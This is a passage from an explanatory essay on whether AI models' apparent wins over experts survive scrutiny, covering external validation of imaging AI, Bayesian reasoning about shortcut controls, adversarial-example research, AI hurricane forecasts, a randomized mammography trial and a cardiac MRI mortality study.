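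Medical imaging has larger samples. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared how 86 algorithms performed on internal and external data. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, 81% of the algorithms did at least somewhat worse on the external data, 49% at least modestly worse and 24% substantially worse.

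Another review, in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, could compare internal and external performance in 77 studies. Performance dropped by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop, and the drop was 10% or less in 78% of the studies. Both reviews suggest that a severe loss is a real risk but affects a minority of the models tested this way.

That minority could be larger among models that nobody has tested externally. Only 31% of the studies in the second review used external validation, and a team that expects a poor result may not try it. But some of the drops may have causes other than shortcuts.

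The risk also varies with the kind of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review from September 2026, lists a speech model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other sources. A brain-scan model in the same review scored 96.4% on the collection it was trained on and 98.2% at another hospital.

Neither imaging review measured how often a claimed win over experts disappears. If a model's score fell by 6%, from 77% to about 72%, it would still beat experts who scored 70%, provided their score didn't change. An older review described by Health Imaging compared algorithms with health professionals. Fewer than half of its studies used external validation. Among those that did and also reported their results transparently, the algorithms and the professionals were about equally accurate. That is a reason to doubt claims that AI was better than professionals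 at the time, but it doesn't support the view that the models had no skill.

### How far a control should move belief

Since nobody has measured the failure rate for expert comparisons in general, the starting point is partly a guess. Bayes' rule shows how far the result of a control should move it:

*P*(sound, given a pass) = *P*(sound) × *P*(pass, given sound) ÷ *P*(pass)

Here a "sound" model is one whose lead comes from skill, and a "shortcut" model is one whose lead comes from a shortcut. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two are equally likely before the test, and that a sound model passes the control 90% of the time and a shortcut model 30% of the time. Sound models can fail because a control sometimes makes the task harder, and shortcut models can pass if the control doesn't affect the cue they use.

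Among 200 such models, 100 would be sound and 100 would use a shortcut. Of these, 90 sound models and 30 shortcut models would pass the control, so a model that passes has a 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75 chance of being sound. Of the 80 that fail, only 10 are sound, so a model that fails has a 0.125 chance. Failing changes the probability more than passing does because sound models rarely fail this control and shortcut models pass it fairly often.

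The result also depends on the starting point.

| Chance that the model is sound, before the control | After passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

Someone who estimates from a list of famous failures may start with a 0.1 probability that a model is sound, and still think it is probably unsound after it passes a test. Relying on such a selected sample can therefore lead people to reject good evidence.

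If a second control has the same pass rates as the first, and its result is independent of the first for each type of model, passing both raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.9. But two controls often miss the same shortcut. If a pneumonia model recognizes portable X-ray machines, it may pass at a second and a third hospital that also use them for their sickest patients, in which case the third hospital adds very little evidence.

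Passing an easy control is also weak evidence that a model is sound. If 85% of shortcut models and 90% of sound ones pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is sound only from 0.50 to 0.51. A convincing heat map could be a control of this kind. When nobody has run a control for the suspected shortcut, we don't know whether models use it. This is the case for BrainBench, whose abstracts may hint at the results.

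### Patterns that experts cannot see

One objection to this distrust is that a model may be using a real signal that experts can't perceive. Calling that signal a shortcut would then mistake the model's advantage over experts for a flaw.

The best-known evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network's answer changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these examples arise because networks rely on patterns that do predict the right answer but that tiny changes can reverse. Many researchers had previously treated them as a malfunction.

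They made this precise for tasks with two classes, labeled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* assigns a number to each image *x*, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

so that it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards both kinds.

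To test whether non-robust features are enough on their own, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a standard network put it in a different class, then labeled it with that class. For example, an image that still clearly looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks only on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

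| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a class fixed by the true one (for example, every dog labeled "cat") | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. Everything a person could see in those training images pointed to the wrong answer, so the networks must have learned from patterns that people don't notice.

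Researchers still dispute what the experiment means. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, describes Eric Wallace's objection that the new labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so its knowledge could have leaked into the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge across. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges their account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features and are closer to blind spots in one network.

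The more important limit for comparisons with experts is that the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a pattern found only in one collection would still help a model on the test images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are tied to meaningful parts of the image from those that are quirks of the dataset. A hospital's image processing could leave such a quirk.

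Buckner, a philosopher, adds a category, the artifact, between real patterns in the world and random noise. An artifact is a systematic pattern created by the interaction between the world and the instrument or method used to study it. It can mislead until someone understands where it comes from. For example, a train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes, although the horn's pitch doesn't change. Once scientists understood this Doppler effect, they could use it to measure how fast weather is approaching.

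Whether a pattern counts as an unwanted artifact can depend on its use. A Fourier series, a common mathematical approximation, overshoots sudden jumps in a signal. The overshoot shows where the jump is but exaggerates its height. Buckner suggests that in a heartbeat recording, the overshoot might help someone time the beats but could cause a serious mistake if used to set a pacemaker's voltage. Buckner recommends analyzing the same data with different methods, since a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to come from any one method.

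*Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* gives a medical example of a pattern that may be real. The AI model was designed to detect weak hearts from ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. Among 832 patients whose hearts pumped normally on ultrasound, 20.4% of those the model had flagged died during follow-up, compared with 9.6% of the others. A test scored against the ultrasound would have counted all the flagged patients in this group as false alarms. After adjustment for other risk factors, the death rate among flagged patients was 1.59 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.05 to 2.42. The model had probably detected some risk that the ultrasound missed, though unrecorded differences between the patients could explain part of the higher death rate.

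A pattern doesn't have to make sense to an expert, as long as it holds where people will use the model. An unexplained sign of disease could hold everywhere, but a pattern produced by a scanner's software could work for years in one hospital and then stop working after an update. External validation and live tests can help distinguish the two.

### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model works, but its developers don't fully understand why, and *WeatherNext* (2026) calls the reason an open research question. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's forecasts were on average as accurate as other leading models' forecasts made a day closer to the event. It uses weather data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometers, 100 times coarser than traditional models, although scientists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required much finer data.

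That was a backtest, but the model has also competed with the US National Hurricane Center in real time. Nobody knew the outcomes in advance, as in the live contests where AI systems have roughly matched professional forecasters. The center's forecasters were also doing their normal job with their normal tools, so the test didn't put them at an artificial disadvantage.

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in the center's own review of the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts and the official forecast came second. The model also beat the official forecasts of storm strength at most time ranges. The review measured skill against a simple baseline that combines the usual behavior of past storms with the current storm's motion.

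Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model again predicted storm paths more accurately than the center in 2026. Through September 6, its path errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% smaller, with the largest lead at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, supplied the figures. He also co-authored DeepMind's paper, but the center's review of 2025 supports the same ranking for paths.

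A shortcut can't easily explain a lead that lasts for two seasons of new storms. The result doesn't show how much the human forecasters add, though. FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking* describes how they use DeepMind's model alongside others, so the official forecasts are partly based on the model's output. The forecasters also give up some accuracy for consistency, because a forecast that jumps back and forth every six hours makes it hard to plan an evacuation.

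Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, shows why average error is not enough to judge a set of forecasts. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors overall, but its predicted track shifted a lot from one forecast to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

Skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at a related one. In 2025, the European weather center's AI model predicted storms' paths well, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple baseline's.

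### A randomized trial of breast screening

Medical AI rarely gets a test as strong as the MASAI trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main results. The trial randomly assigned women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

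The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The difference of 11 has a standard error of about 13, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers. AI support did meet the trial's standard for being no worse.

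According to epocrates, AI-supported screening also found a significantly larger share of the cancers than standard screening, which found 73.8%, and both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Earlier results from the trial showed a 29% increase in cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

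Randomization makes a confound an unlikely explanation for the result. An AI system that only recognized the clinic or the machine could hardly have helped radiologists find more cancers in one of two similar groups. Measuring interval cancers also avoids a weakness of the CheXNet comparison, which depended on agreement between readers.

But the trial compared radiologists with and without AI support, so it can't show that AI alone reads mammograms better than they do. It took place in one country's screening program. The share of cancers found is an imperfect measure of benefit because it also rises when screening finds slow-growing tumors that would never have caused harm. The trial's results so far don't show whether fewer women die.

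### Heart scans judged by survival

A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 did use deaths to compare AI with clinicians. It covered 27,382 patients in the UK and the US who had had a heart MRI. An AI system measured each patient's ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. The researchers compared these values with those in the patients' routine medical reports. According to International Business Times' *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds* (2026), 3,458 patients died during a median follow-up of 5.6 years.

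Deaths are a better standard than another doctor's opinion, because neither side's measurement determines the right answer. Nobody corrected the AI system's measurements by hand. Its original task also makes a shortcut less likely. Its developers had trained it to outline the heart chamber, and that training did not reward learning which scanners or hospitals were associated with higher death rates.

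*AI Cardiac MRI Beats Clinicians at Predicting Mortality* (Yesil, 2026) reports its results as a concordance index, a version of AUC for survival times. The index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who died earlier had the higher predicted risk.

| Predictor | AI measurement | Clinicians' measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction alone | 0.669 | 0.637 |
| Ejection fraction, age and sex | 0.781 | 0.777 |

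Once age and sex were included, the AI measurement put only about four more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order. Yesil concludes that a gain this small would rarely change an individual patient's risk category. But the AI values did contain extra information, since adding them to the clinicians' values improved the predictions considerably, while adding the clinicians' values to the AI's helped only slightly.

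Headlines about AI outperforming doctors at predicting death overstate what the study showed, because the clinicians were measuring the heart and weren't asked to predict who would die. Their values came from routine reports by many people, so part of the AI system's advantage may come from applying the same method every time, as with the simple formulas that Meehl studied. That is a real advantage over routine practice, but it doesn't show that the system would beat an expert who had unlimited time.

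Treatment may also have affected the comparison. Doctors use the reported ejection fraction to decide who gets heart drugs or an implanted device. If a low reported value led to treatment that kept the patient alive, that value would look like a poor predictor of death. A patient with a normal reported value but a low AI value might have gone untreated. The AI measurement could therefore have predicted deaths slightly better even if the two measurements were equally accurate. To find out whether the difference matters to patients, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to treatment based on one measurement or the other.
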